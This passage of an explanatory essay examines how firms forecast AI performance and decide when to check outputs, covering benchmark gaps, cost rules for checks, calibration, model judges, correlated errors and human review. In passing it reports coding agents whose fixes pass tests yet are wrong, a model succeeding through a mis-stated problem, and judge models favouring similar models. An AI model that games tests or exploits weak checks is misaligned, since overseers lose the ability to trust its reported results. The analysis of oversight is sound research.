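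When the researchers divided the banking tasks into two groups, models that did better or worse than forecast on one group tended to do the same on the other, so these departures from the forecast were not just noise. A bank could therefore learn from a fairly small trial what the benchmarks had missed. The experiment covers only one kind of work, so it doesn't show whether a model that breaks a bank's rules would also break an insurer's.

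### Passing the tests and doing the job

An accurate forecast of a benchmark score can still mislead a buyer if the benchmark counts the wrong thing as success. This is easiest to check in software, because experienced developers can review the same work that programs score.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) used 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' own automated tests on 38% of them (±19 percentage points). METR reviewed some of the agent's work by hand and found that none of it was ready to use without changes. The code often did the main job correctly but had problems such as too few tests, poor formatting or low general quality.

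A larger study used SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark in which agents try to fix real problems in open-source software and their fixes are tested. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four developers who maintain three of the projects reviewed 296 contributions by AI agents. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) concludes that the developers would have rejected about half of the contributions that passed the tests. This estimate accounts for maintainers' somewhat inconsistent decisions, which METR measured by having them review contributions written by people.

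METR found that the share of contributions the maintainers would accept was, on average, 24 points lower than the benchmark score. Some rejected contributions were only untidy, but others broke unrelated code or failed at the main task. A forecast accurate to within BenchPress's 4.6 points of the benchmark score would still poorly predict how much code the project could use.

The agents in this study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and they had no chance to revise their work. A human developer would normally get comments and try again, so METR doesn't treat the rejections as a limit on what the agents could do. But newer models still fall short of professional standards on some tasks, including the ones Epoch AI took from its own work.

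Automatic scores can also be too low. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests in open-source projects often check for one solution, because a developer wrote them for a specific change. Shi and colleagues found a task whose tests required exact log messages that the instructions never mentioned, so a correct solution would fail. They rejected as broken about a third of the hardest tasks they reviewed. As models approach the top of a benchmark, a growing share of their remaining failures may come from broken tasks.

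Scores can also be too high if the training data includes the problems or their solutions. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified partly for this reason, as it explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

Benchmarks are better at predicting which model will do professional work best than how much of its work will be acceptable. Zhu found that tests imitating paid work ranked models much as academic tests did. But the scoring rules in tests that imitate work may differ from an employer's. To convert a benchmark score into a rate of acceptable work, a firm needs an expert to judge a sample of outputs, and the conversion may change with the next model.

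### Work that is hard to score

Software can at least be checked with tests, unlike much open-ended work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. The contingent explanation would account for such a gap, because models are easiest to train on tasks whose answers a program can check. Benchmarks also tend to use those tasks, so a forecast based on benchmarks would be too optimistic about open-ended work.

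The 27-hour time horizon applies only to tasks with checkable answers, but Kinniment and colleagues at METR report that models are also getting better at tasks that are hard to score. The gap between the two could still grow. If success rose from 60% to 90% on checkable tasks and from 30% to 45% on open-ended ones, the gap would widen from 30 percentage points to 45. A forecaster who expected progress on checkable tasks to bring some progress on open-ended ones would be right, but one who expected equal gains would overestimate success on open-ended tasks by 15 points.

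The maintainers applied an open-ended standard to code that a program had also scored, so their reviews allow a small comparison of the two rates. The share of code they would accept appears to have been rising more slowly than benchmark scores, although METR considers this finding weaker than the finding that a gap exists between the two.

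## When automatic checks on outputs are justified

However a firm forecasts a system's performance, some outputs will probably be wrong. A run-time check can catch some of those mistakes before they do damage, but it costs money and also flags some good work. Six numbers determine whether it is worth having:

- *p*, the chance that an output is wrong
- *d*, the share of errors the check catches
- *L*, the loss from a missed error, beyond what it would have cost to redo the job
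- *c*, the cost of checking one output
- *f*, the false-alarm rate, which is the share of good outputs the check flags
- *r*, the cost of a false alarm, such as the time someone spends finding that nothing is wrong

Checking an output saves *L* if the output is wrong and the check catches it, so the average saving is *p* × *d* × *L*. The firm pays *c* every time. It also pays *r* when the check flags a good output, which adds (1 − *p*) × *f* × *r* on average. The check therefore pays when

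*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *r*

Suppose a check costs $3 per output, catches 70% of errors and flags 10% of good outputs. A missed error costs $200 and a false alarm costs $10. If *p* is the probability that an output contains an error, checking it saves an average of 140*p* dollars and costs an average of 3 + (1 − *p*) dollars. These amounts are equal when *p* = 4/141, or about 2.8%. The firm should check outputs with a higher probability of error and release the rest unchecked.

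The rule depends on how many errors remain and how much they cost, not on how hard they are to foresee. Flat gets one job in five wrong at random, and checking its work gains about $24 a job. A system that fails on one job in 100, in ways nobody can predict, isn't worth checking at these prices. So unevenness alone doesn't make checks necessary, contrary to the assumption in the first of the four views.

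Checking every output is much easier to justify when a single mistake could be ruinous. If a missed error costs $1 million, checking breaks even at an error risk of about one in 175,000. Showing by trial that a system is that safe would take about 525,000 runs without a failure, so no affordable trial could justify skipping a $3 check. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey (2026) contrasts such work with work where one success is enough, such as the search for a proof. There, a cheap and reliable check makes a system useful even if it nearly always fails, because people can discard the failures.

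### How forecasts make checking cheaper

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs. A forecast by type of job shows that 800 of them have a 1% risk of error and 200 have a 21% risk, so the average risk is 5%. With the same check as before, the results are:

| Outputs checked | Errors caught | Losses avoided | Cost of checks | Cost of false alarms | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 35 | $7,000 | $3,000 | $950 | $3,050 |
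| The 200 risky ones | 29.4 | $5,880 | $600 | $158 | $5,122 |
| The other 800 | 5.6 | $1,120 | $2,400 | $792 | −$2,072 |

A firm that knew only the average error rate of 5% should check every output. With the forecast, it can check only the risky outputs and gain about $2,070 more. Five or six extra errors get through, but catching them would cost more than the errors themselves.

This works only if the forecast is roughly right. If the 800 supposedly safe outputs had a 4% risk, leaving them unchecked would cost the firm about $1,300 more than checking them. The firm can guard against this by regularly examining a small random sample of the unchecked outputs.

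### Declining to use the system

A firm can also keep the system away from a risky job altogether. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the classic rule for this to Chow's 1970 work on the tradeoff between errors and refusals. The system should refuse to answer when the expected loss from an error is larger than the loss from refusing.

Suppose a person can do any job for $30 without mistakes. Redoing a job after a caught error also costs $30, and a missed error costs $230 in total. If the system's risk of error on a job is *p*, then without a check it should do the job only if 230*p* is less than 30, so *p* must be below 13%.

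The $3 check raises that limit. A checked output costs $4 + $89*p* on average, including the check, false alarms, missed errors and redone jobs. This is less than $30 if the risk is below 29%. The firm should release outputs with a risk below 2.8%, check those between 2.8% and 29%, and give riskier jobs to a person.

Chow's rule can also be used to score a system that may decline to answer. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a right answer scores 1 − *τ*, a wrong one scores −*τ*, and declining scores 0. A refusal threshold of 13% corresponds to a *τ* of 0.87, so one wrong answer cancels out almost seven right ones. Answering raises the total score only if more than 87% of the answers are right.

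Selective prediction, which El-Yaniv and Wiener formalised in 2010, is the modern version. The system answers only when a confidence score passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of jobs it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Plotting selective risk against coverage at every threshold gives a risk-coverage curve (*Knowing When Not to Answer*, 2026). For the 1,000 outputs above, risk is 5% at full coverage and 1% at 80% coverage. If the scores were unrelated to correctness, risk would stay at 5% however many jobs the system declined.

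Real curves are often less favourable. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared two scores for Qwen-7B, a small model answering school science questions. One was the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer, and the other came from asking the model to verify the answer. At 80% coverage, the error rate was 36.9% with average probability and 27.1% with verification. A user willing to accept 10% errors could have kept 0.9% of the answers with average probability and 46.3% with verification. On questions about common misconceptions, verification helped less, and a third score, based on the answer's total probability, did better than both.

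### Guarantees and their conditions

A threshold that kept errors low on past jobs may have done so by luck. Conformal methods correct for this. Suppose a firm has 499 past jobs with known answers, and wants at most a 2% chance that the system will answer the next job and get it wrong. For each threshold, the firm counts the past jobs that the system would have answered wrongly, *k*. It then chooses the loosest threshold for which

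(*k* + 1)/(499 + 1) ≤ 0.02

This allows nine errors. The added 1 in the numerator counts the next job as an error, which makes up for the limited sample.

The method works with any model and any confidence score, but it assumes that the past jobs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. A random sample from an unchanging stream of invoices meets this condition, but last year's invoices may not if the firm has since gained a supplier.

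The guarantee can also fail when the model changes. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) set thresholds using claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to claims by a smaller open model. The share of correct claims sometimes fell below the promised level, particularly when that level was high. Some scoring methods still met the promised level, but they let far fewer claims through.

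Even when the assumption holds, the 2% limit applies to all jobs, including those the system declines. If the system answers only half the jobs, up to 4% of its answers may be wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) instead aims to limit the error rate among the answers a system gives, which is what a user needs to know. If the errors all fall in one type of job that makes up a tenth of the work, the system could also get 20% of those jobs wrong and still meet the 2% limit.

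### A model's confidence in its own answers

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) did this with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. The model listed open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, with an estimate for each. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The estimates averaged 62%, but the model solved nine of the problems, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for estimating 50% every time.

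Ranking the problems by the model's stated confidence was more useful, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved four of the 17 problems that it had given itself at least a 75% chance of solving, and five of the other 70. Nine successes are too few for precise figures, but they show why a firm shouldn't use a model's stated confidence directly in the rule. It can instead group past outputs by stated confidence and use each group's actual error rate as *p*.

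A firm needs to check calibration separately for each model and type of work. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested models on reading charts. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6-sol got 97% of the questions right and Gemini-3.1-Pro got 84%. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both worse calibrated on mathematics and logic than on trivia. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared leading models and found that newer models are not necessarily better calibrated. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, tended to be underconfident.

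In *Beyond Calibration*, models often judged their answers more accurately after working them out, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's judgments got worse on logic problems. Its calibration error rose from 0.34 before answering to 0.47 afterwards, and its AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70. The reasoning may have made it overconfident.

If a model can predict that its answer will be bad, a firm can send the question elsewhere without paying for that answer. In *RPRA* (April 2026), Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues asked 11 models to predict, before answering, whether a judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, would grade each answer "great", "ok" or "bad". The questions came from five datasets covering medicine, general facts, competition mathematics, scientific programming and university subjects. Without help, small models typically did no better than random guessing. Reasoning models often did better, but results varied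 greatly between datasets.

The researchers then gave each model a report card listing its most common grade on each dataset. This raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B's predictions by an average of 55 percentage points. Training it on past grades instead raised accuracy by 52 points. These are the study's headline figures, but both come from that one small model. With the report card, the other ten models' changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 37.

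A model can do well on this test just by recognising the dataset and repeating the grade on its card. That could help route whole categories of question, but it would not help predict which mathematics problem a model will get wrong. The study did not test a system that routes questions.

### Tests

A test compares an output with a requirement, so it doesn't depend on anyone's confidence. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined three coding tools' software fixes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. When they ran each project's full set of tests, 7.8% of the fixes failed. They also compared the behaviour of the fixes with that of human ones, inspected a sample of those that differed, and estimated that 11% of the fixes that passed were wrong.

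That 11% is a share of the fixes that passed, so it doesn't measure how many of the wrong fixes the tests missed. The wrong fixes raised the tools' success rates by 6.4 points, which implies that about 58% of attempts passed and about 52% were right. If the tests rejected no good fixes, they let through about 6 of the 48 wrong fixes in every 100 attempts, so *d* was roughly 87%.

How often work that passes its tests is wrong depends heavily on who chose the tests. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) used problems from programming contests, whose tests are designed to catch wrong solutions. Of 216 passing fixes that differed from the reference solution, only four were wrong. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) studied 893 runs in which a coding agent chose what to test. Even when the agent ran the file that held the right tests and saw a pass, 28% of its fixes failed the hidden tests used for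 scoring. When it ran only its own script, 40% failed.

Tests can also reject good work, though this seems uncommon when people have vetted the tests. METR found that SWE-bench Verified's tests had rejected valid fixes on one of 27 issues. Checks written by models reject good work far more often. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. These programs rejected 79% to 96% of bad solutions, but accepted only 21% to 70% of good ones.

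In the example with 1,000 outputs, a check that caught 90% of errors but flagged half of the good outputs would catch ten more errors than the original check. It would also produce 475 false alarms, reducing the net gain from $3,050 to $1,250. A firm choosing between checks therefore needs to measure the errors caught, the good work kept and the cost together, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends.

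### Proof checkers

Mathematics has the most reliable checks. In a language such as Lean, a small program called the kernel verifies every step of a proof, so it rejects any proof with a mistake in the reasoning. But as *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) points out, the kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement being proved matches the problem someone wanted to solve.

Translating a problem into a formal statement is difficult even for experts. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote formal versions of 50 recent theorems by hand and reviewed each one closely. AI models then audited the statements and found mistakes in 11, which the team fixed before release. In a larger public collection of 3,604 formal statements, contributors have made 511 such corrections.

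A system can exploit a mistake of this kind without any error in its proof. In Khaitan and colleagues' study of open problems, two of the model's answers were correct only because the researchers' versions of the problems left out a condition. One version allowed a quantity to be zero, which made one of its equations meaningless.

The same limit applies to simpler work. A program can check that the lines on an invoice add up to the total, but not that the system read the right invoice. *SoK* (2026), a review of formal methods for checking facts, compares formal proofs with conformal guarantees. A formal proof covers every case that fits a written specification, while a conformal guarantee needs no specification but allows some errors and assumes exchangeability. Neither is stronger in every respect, so a firm can use proofs where it can write a specification and conformal guarantees elsewhere.

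### Models as judges

Much office work has neither a test nor a specification, so firms often have one model judge another's output. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured how many errors such judges catch, using mathematics problems with known answers that were hidden from the judge. GPT-4o-mini caught 88% of the errors made by a very small model, but only 45% of those made by a model with 14 billion parameters, because the stronger model's mistakes were subtler. In the earlier example, that drop in *d* would raise the break-even risk from 2.3% to 4.4%.

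On hard problems, GPT-4o-mini as a judge caught 58% of one model's errors, while two stronger judges caught 91% to 95%. But one of them, GPT-4.1, flagged 46% of the answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected about 15% of the right ones. These results come from single runs by a small company on models that are now old.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found the same pattern with 15 models that each wrote and judged answers. Errors by stronger models were harder to detect. Problem difficulty mainly affected whether judges accepted correct answers, so false alarms were more common on hard problems. A firm that moves to a better system should therefore measure again how well its check detects errors, because the check may catch a smaller share of them even though the new system will make fewer.

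The firm can't do this from the check's own records, which don't include the errors it misses. In one experiment, Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained a model on corrections of the answers its judge had rejected. The judge's verdicts suggested a steady error rate of about 3%, while the true rate varied between 14% and 32%. Detecting the difference required a sample with independently known answers.

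A judge's overall accuracy can also be misleading. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that if 10% of statements are wrong, a judge must be more than 90% accurate to beat someone who accepts everything. That standard is right only if a missed error costs the same as a false alarm. In the example, where the average risk is 5%, the check is right about 89% of the time, compared with 95% for accepting everything. The check still gains $3,050 because a missed error costs 20 times as much as a false alarm.

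### Errors that models share

A second model may miss an error because it would have made the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with four options, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another set, with more options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that were wrong chose the same option 87% of the time.

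Models also tend to fail on the same questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39.

To see how this affects *d*, suppose a system and its checker each get 20% of four-option questions wrong. The checker answers every question itself and flags any answer that differs from its own, so it misses an error only when it makes the same one. If the two models' errors were independent, the checker would be wrong on 20% of the questions the system got wrong and would pick the same wrong option a third of those times, so it would miss 0.2 × 1/3, or about 7%, of the errors.

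With a correlation of 0.39, the checker would be wrong on 51% of the questions the system got wrong (0.2 + 0.39 × 0.8). The table shows how many of the system's 200 errors in 1,000 questions the checker would miss.

| Relation between the models' errors | Checker also wrong | Same wrong option | *d* | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 33% | 93% | 13 |
| Often on the same questions | 51% | 33% | 83% | 34 |
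| Same questions, and options matching as in Kim and colleagues | 51% | 60% | 69% | 61 |
| Same questions, and options matching as on Colombian law | 51% | 87% | 55% | 89 |

The figures come from different tests, so they don't describe any real pair of models. But they show that a firm that assumed independence could expect 13 missed errors and get 61 or more.

Choosing a checker from another company only partly avoids shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, but that more accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes became more alike as their ability grew. It also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy.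 If these trends continue, *d* will keep falling for checks of this kind.

Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, they are worth about

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes. For the nine judges, that is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. On the Colombian questions, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which.

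Running checks one after another has a similar limit. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models checks that each catch 70% of errors on their own, with a correlation of 0.3 between any two verdicts on the same error. The errors that get past the first check are mostly the deceptive ones, so the second catches only 49% of them. The third catches 38% of what is left, the fourth 31% and the fifth 26%. If half of the answers were wrong at the start, 4.7% of those that pass all five checks are still wrong, compared with 0.24% if the checks were independent.

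At these catch rates, a second check is worthwhile for the 200 risky outputs in the earlier example. It gains about $4 for each output that passed the first check, if its false alarms are independent of the first check's. A third check would cost slightly more than it saved.

Han's calculation is theoretical, but it suggests paying for a different kind of check before another of the same kind. For example, after one model has judged an invoice entry, a program that compares the supplier's bank details with the firm's records is likely to find more of the remaining errors than a second model reading the same scan.

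## Whether human reviewers catch the errors that forecasts miss

People are the obvious choice for a different kind of review after an automatic check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people for evaluation.

The value of human review, like that of an automatic check, depends partly on *d*, the share of errors caught. In two recent experiments with planted errors, reviewers caught 39% and 44% of them. Reviewers tend to catch a smaller share when errors are rare, so they are likely to do worst on outputs forecast to be safe.

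### Reasons for human review

The usual argument for human review is that a person judges independently and so notices what the system got wrong. People may also know the context. For example, a clerk may remember that a supplier changed banks last month. Mollick noticed that a website was joyless, which his AI critics had missed.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to supervise agents while the agents work, and that checking the finished output isn't enough. Agents are built to be flexible, so nobody can list every sequence of actions they might take or test them all beforehand. The argument from jaggedness is the same, except that software does the supervising instead of people.

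Another reason for human review is accountability, because a person should have to answer for a decision that harms someone. Many people also think that decisions about bail or welfare should respond to individual circumstances, and that it is dehumanising to be judged by an algorithm. A reviewer could serve these purposes without catching many errors.

Sometimes the law requires oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or as safety parts of regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, which requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

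- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

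These rules do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. Article 14 does not require anyone to read every output, and it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

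### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together, and the full set gave 370 comparisons. The paper reports each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

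On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone, but when the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference:

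| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Adding people removed almost two-thirds of the AI's errors on the bird task but led to more errors on the hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

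If that is right, a firm needs to know how its reviewers compare with the system on the task, and a forecast can help with that. Review will also become harder to justify for accuracy's sake as systems overtake people on more tasks.

This evidence is limited because the experiments predate today's models and about 85% of the comparisons involved choosing from a fixed set of options. On tasks such as writing, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, but the difference could have been due to chance. The results also varied widely, and the analysis only partly accounted for this variation.

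### Trials with planted errors

In newer studies, researchers plant errors in AI output to see how professionals respond. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

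Despite their training, doctors given flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free ones. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the error-free group.

But the second group did not always copy the flawed advice. If these doctors did as well as the first group on the three cases with sound advice, they must have been right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice to average 76.1%. Some of them may never have seen the errors, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether access to a system that is wrong half the time was worse than no system.

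Programmers missed more errors in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 36 people who knew Python worked with a coding agent on six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks provided. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functionality.

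Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Among the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, this rating averaged almost a point higher for the task where they caught it.

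Visible failures made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task whose checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group is very small, and some tasks were much harder than others, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the task.

Both experiments used artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most research on the subject does the same. Doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in actual clinics in which some doctors received assessments from a chatbot before seeing patients. The researchers could not tell these doctors' notes from those of doctors without the chatbot, which suggests that the doctors weren't copying it.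 The researchers didn't plant errors, though, so the trial doesn't show how many the doctors would have caught.

### Deference, time and fatigue

People often defer to automated advice even when they have the skill to reject it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a category they believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

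Fluent answers may add to this effect. In the consultant experiment, GPT-4 made even wrong recommendations more persuasive. But *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluent language increases deference, and the radiologists deferred to a category presented without any prose.

People also defer more when an answer is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Part of the reason may be that checking takes time. Suppose a clerk needs six minutes to enter an invoice and five to properly check one the system has entered. The system then saves only one minute per invoice, and a firm that expected to save more will be tempted to hurry the clerk. In the programming experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though they probably spent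 some of the extra time fixing it.

Partial checks catch only some errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer, which had to check nine financial figures in a draft by looking them up. It caught 32% of the flawed drafts with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. These percentages may not apply to people, but a person who checks only three of the nine figures can also miss an error in the other six.

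Fatigue is a plausible cause of missed errors in long shifts, but these experiments are too short to show it. In the programming study, participants caught 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. By the later tasks, they had more practice and had seen the results of their earlier work. The volume of work could be a greater problem than fatigue. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that people who review AI-written research may be pressured to get through large amounts of it quickly.

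### Rare errors

Reviewers also catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in airport baggage screening and radiology. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which students classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones. When half were cancerous, they missed a smaller share but raised more false alarms.

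A simple calculation shows how this can happen even if the reviewer's eyesight and effort never change. Suppose each output gives the reviewer some level of suspicion. For good outputs the level averages 0, for wrong ones it averages 2, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer flags any output above a threshold. If a share *p* of the outputs is wrong, and the reviewer treats a missed error as *R* times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is

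1 + ½ × log((1 − *p*)/(*p* × *R*))

The threshold rises as errors become rarer, because a slightly odd output is then more likely to be a good one. For 10,000 outputs, the reviewer catches:

| Share of outputs wrong | Errors | Caught if *R* = 1 | Caught if *R* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,241 (62%) | 1,929 (96%) |
| 5% | 500 | 159 (32%) | 424 (85%) |
| 1% | 100 | 10 (10%) | 58 (58%) |

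In the *R* = 1 column, the number of errors falls by a factor of 20 from top to bottom, but the number caught falls by a factor of more than 120. The rule for when a check is worthwhile treats *d* as fixed. For human reviewers, *d* may fall along with *p*, in which case review loses value faster than it would if *d* stayed fixed.

The distance of 2 between good and wrong outputs is only an illustration, but it gives realistic results. With 10% of outputs wrong and *R* = 1, the reviewer misses 54% of the errors, close to the students' 51%. The catch rate drops further if errors also become subtler as systems improve. With 5% of outputs wrong, reducing the distance from 2 to 1.5 lowers the catch rate from 32% to 11%.

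The two columns also show that a firm can cause the problem by rewarding the wrong thing. In the earlier example of a $3 check, a missed error cost 20 times as much as a false alarm. If a firm with those costs judges reviewers by the share of decisions they get right, it rewards them for acting as if *R* were 1. With *R* at 20 and 5% of outputs wrong, reviewers would catch 85% of errors instead of 32%, but would also flag about one in six good outputs.

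Many current systems have error rates in the lower rows. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites clinical summaries written by language models, of which 1.47% contained invented statements and 3.45% left something out. It argues that at such rates a reader can miss the individual errors, while the harm can still build up across many summaries. It also cites a court filing that contained non-existent cases. Neither the lawyer who filed it nor the trial judge noticed, and the judge's order relied on those cases.

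### Green's case against oversight rules

If reviewers miss many errors, a rule that requires human review may do harm by making a bad system look safe. Green (2021) makes this argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, drawing on 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made solely by algorithms, some require that a person be able to overrule the algorithm, and some call for "meaningful" oversight.

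Green argues that none of these works reliably. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve them without reviewing them. People who are allowed to overrule an algorithm often do so in the wrong cases. Police in London, for instance, judged matches from a facial recognition system to be right three times as often as they were, and American judges often overruled recommendations to release defendants. Policies on "meaningful" oversight don't define it, and the explanations they recommend can make people trust wrong advice more.

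According to Green, such rules give false comfort to policymakers and the public, and they shift blame from the leaders who chose a system to the front-line staff who operate it. His example of false comfort is *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing if they also used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that if scores may only inform decisions that judges would have reached anyway, there is no reason to use them. Scores can improve sentences only by influencing them, and the judge's discretion is then weak protection against a wrong score.

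*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) cites research suggesting that keeping a person involved makes people more willing to use AI but may reduce accuracy. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a person does not by itself improve outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability.

One reply to Green is that people can oversee algorithms well under the right conditions. Vaccaro and colleagues found gains where people were better than the AI, and Green himself cites child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. These findings are a good reason to reject the claim that human review never works, but they don't justify requiring review without checking whether the conditions are right.

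Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight and names automation bias, so the Act's defenders can say that it takes the criticism into account. But the doctors in Pakistan had been trained to evaluate AI output and still did worse with flawed advice, so awareness of the bias isn't enough. The Act would address Green's criticism better if it required evidence that overseers catch errors.

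One can also defend human review on grounds of dignity or accountability alone. A person denied benefits may want to explain their situation to someone with the power to change the decision, however accurate such changes are on average. That justifies giving reviewers real authority and time to listen, but not telling the public that they make the system accurate.

Green would still allow human oversight. He proposes that an agency justify its use of an algorithm in writing, including evidence that the planned oversight works, and then get public approval before using it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* implies an objection to relying on this process, because no justification written in advance can anticipate everything an agent will do. But supervising an agent during use requires competent people, so the agency would still need the evidence Green asks for.

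### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

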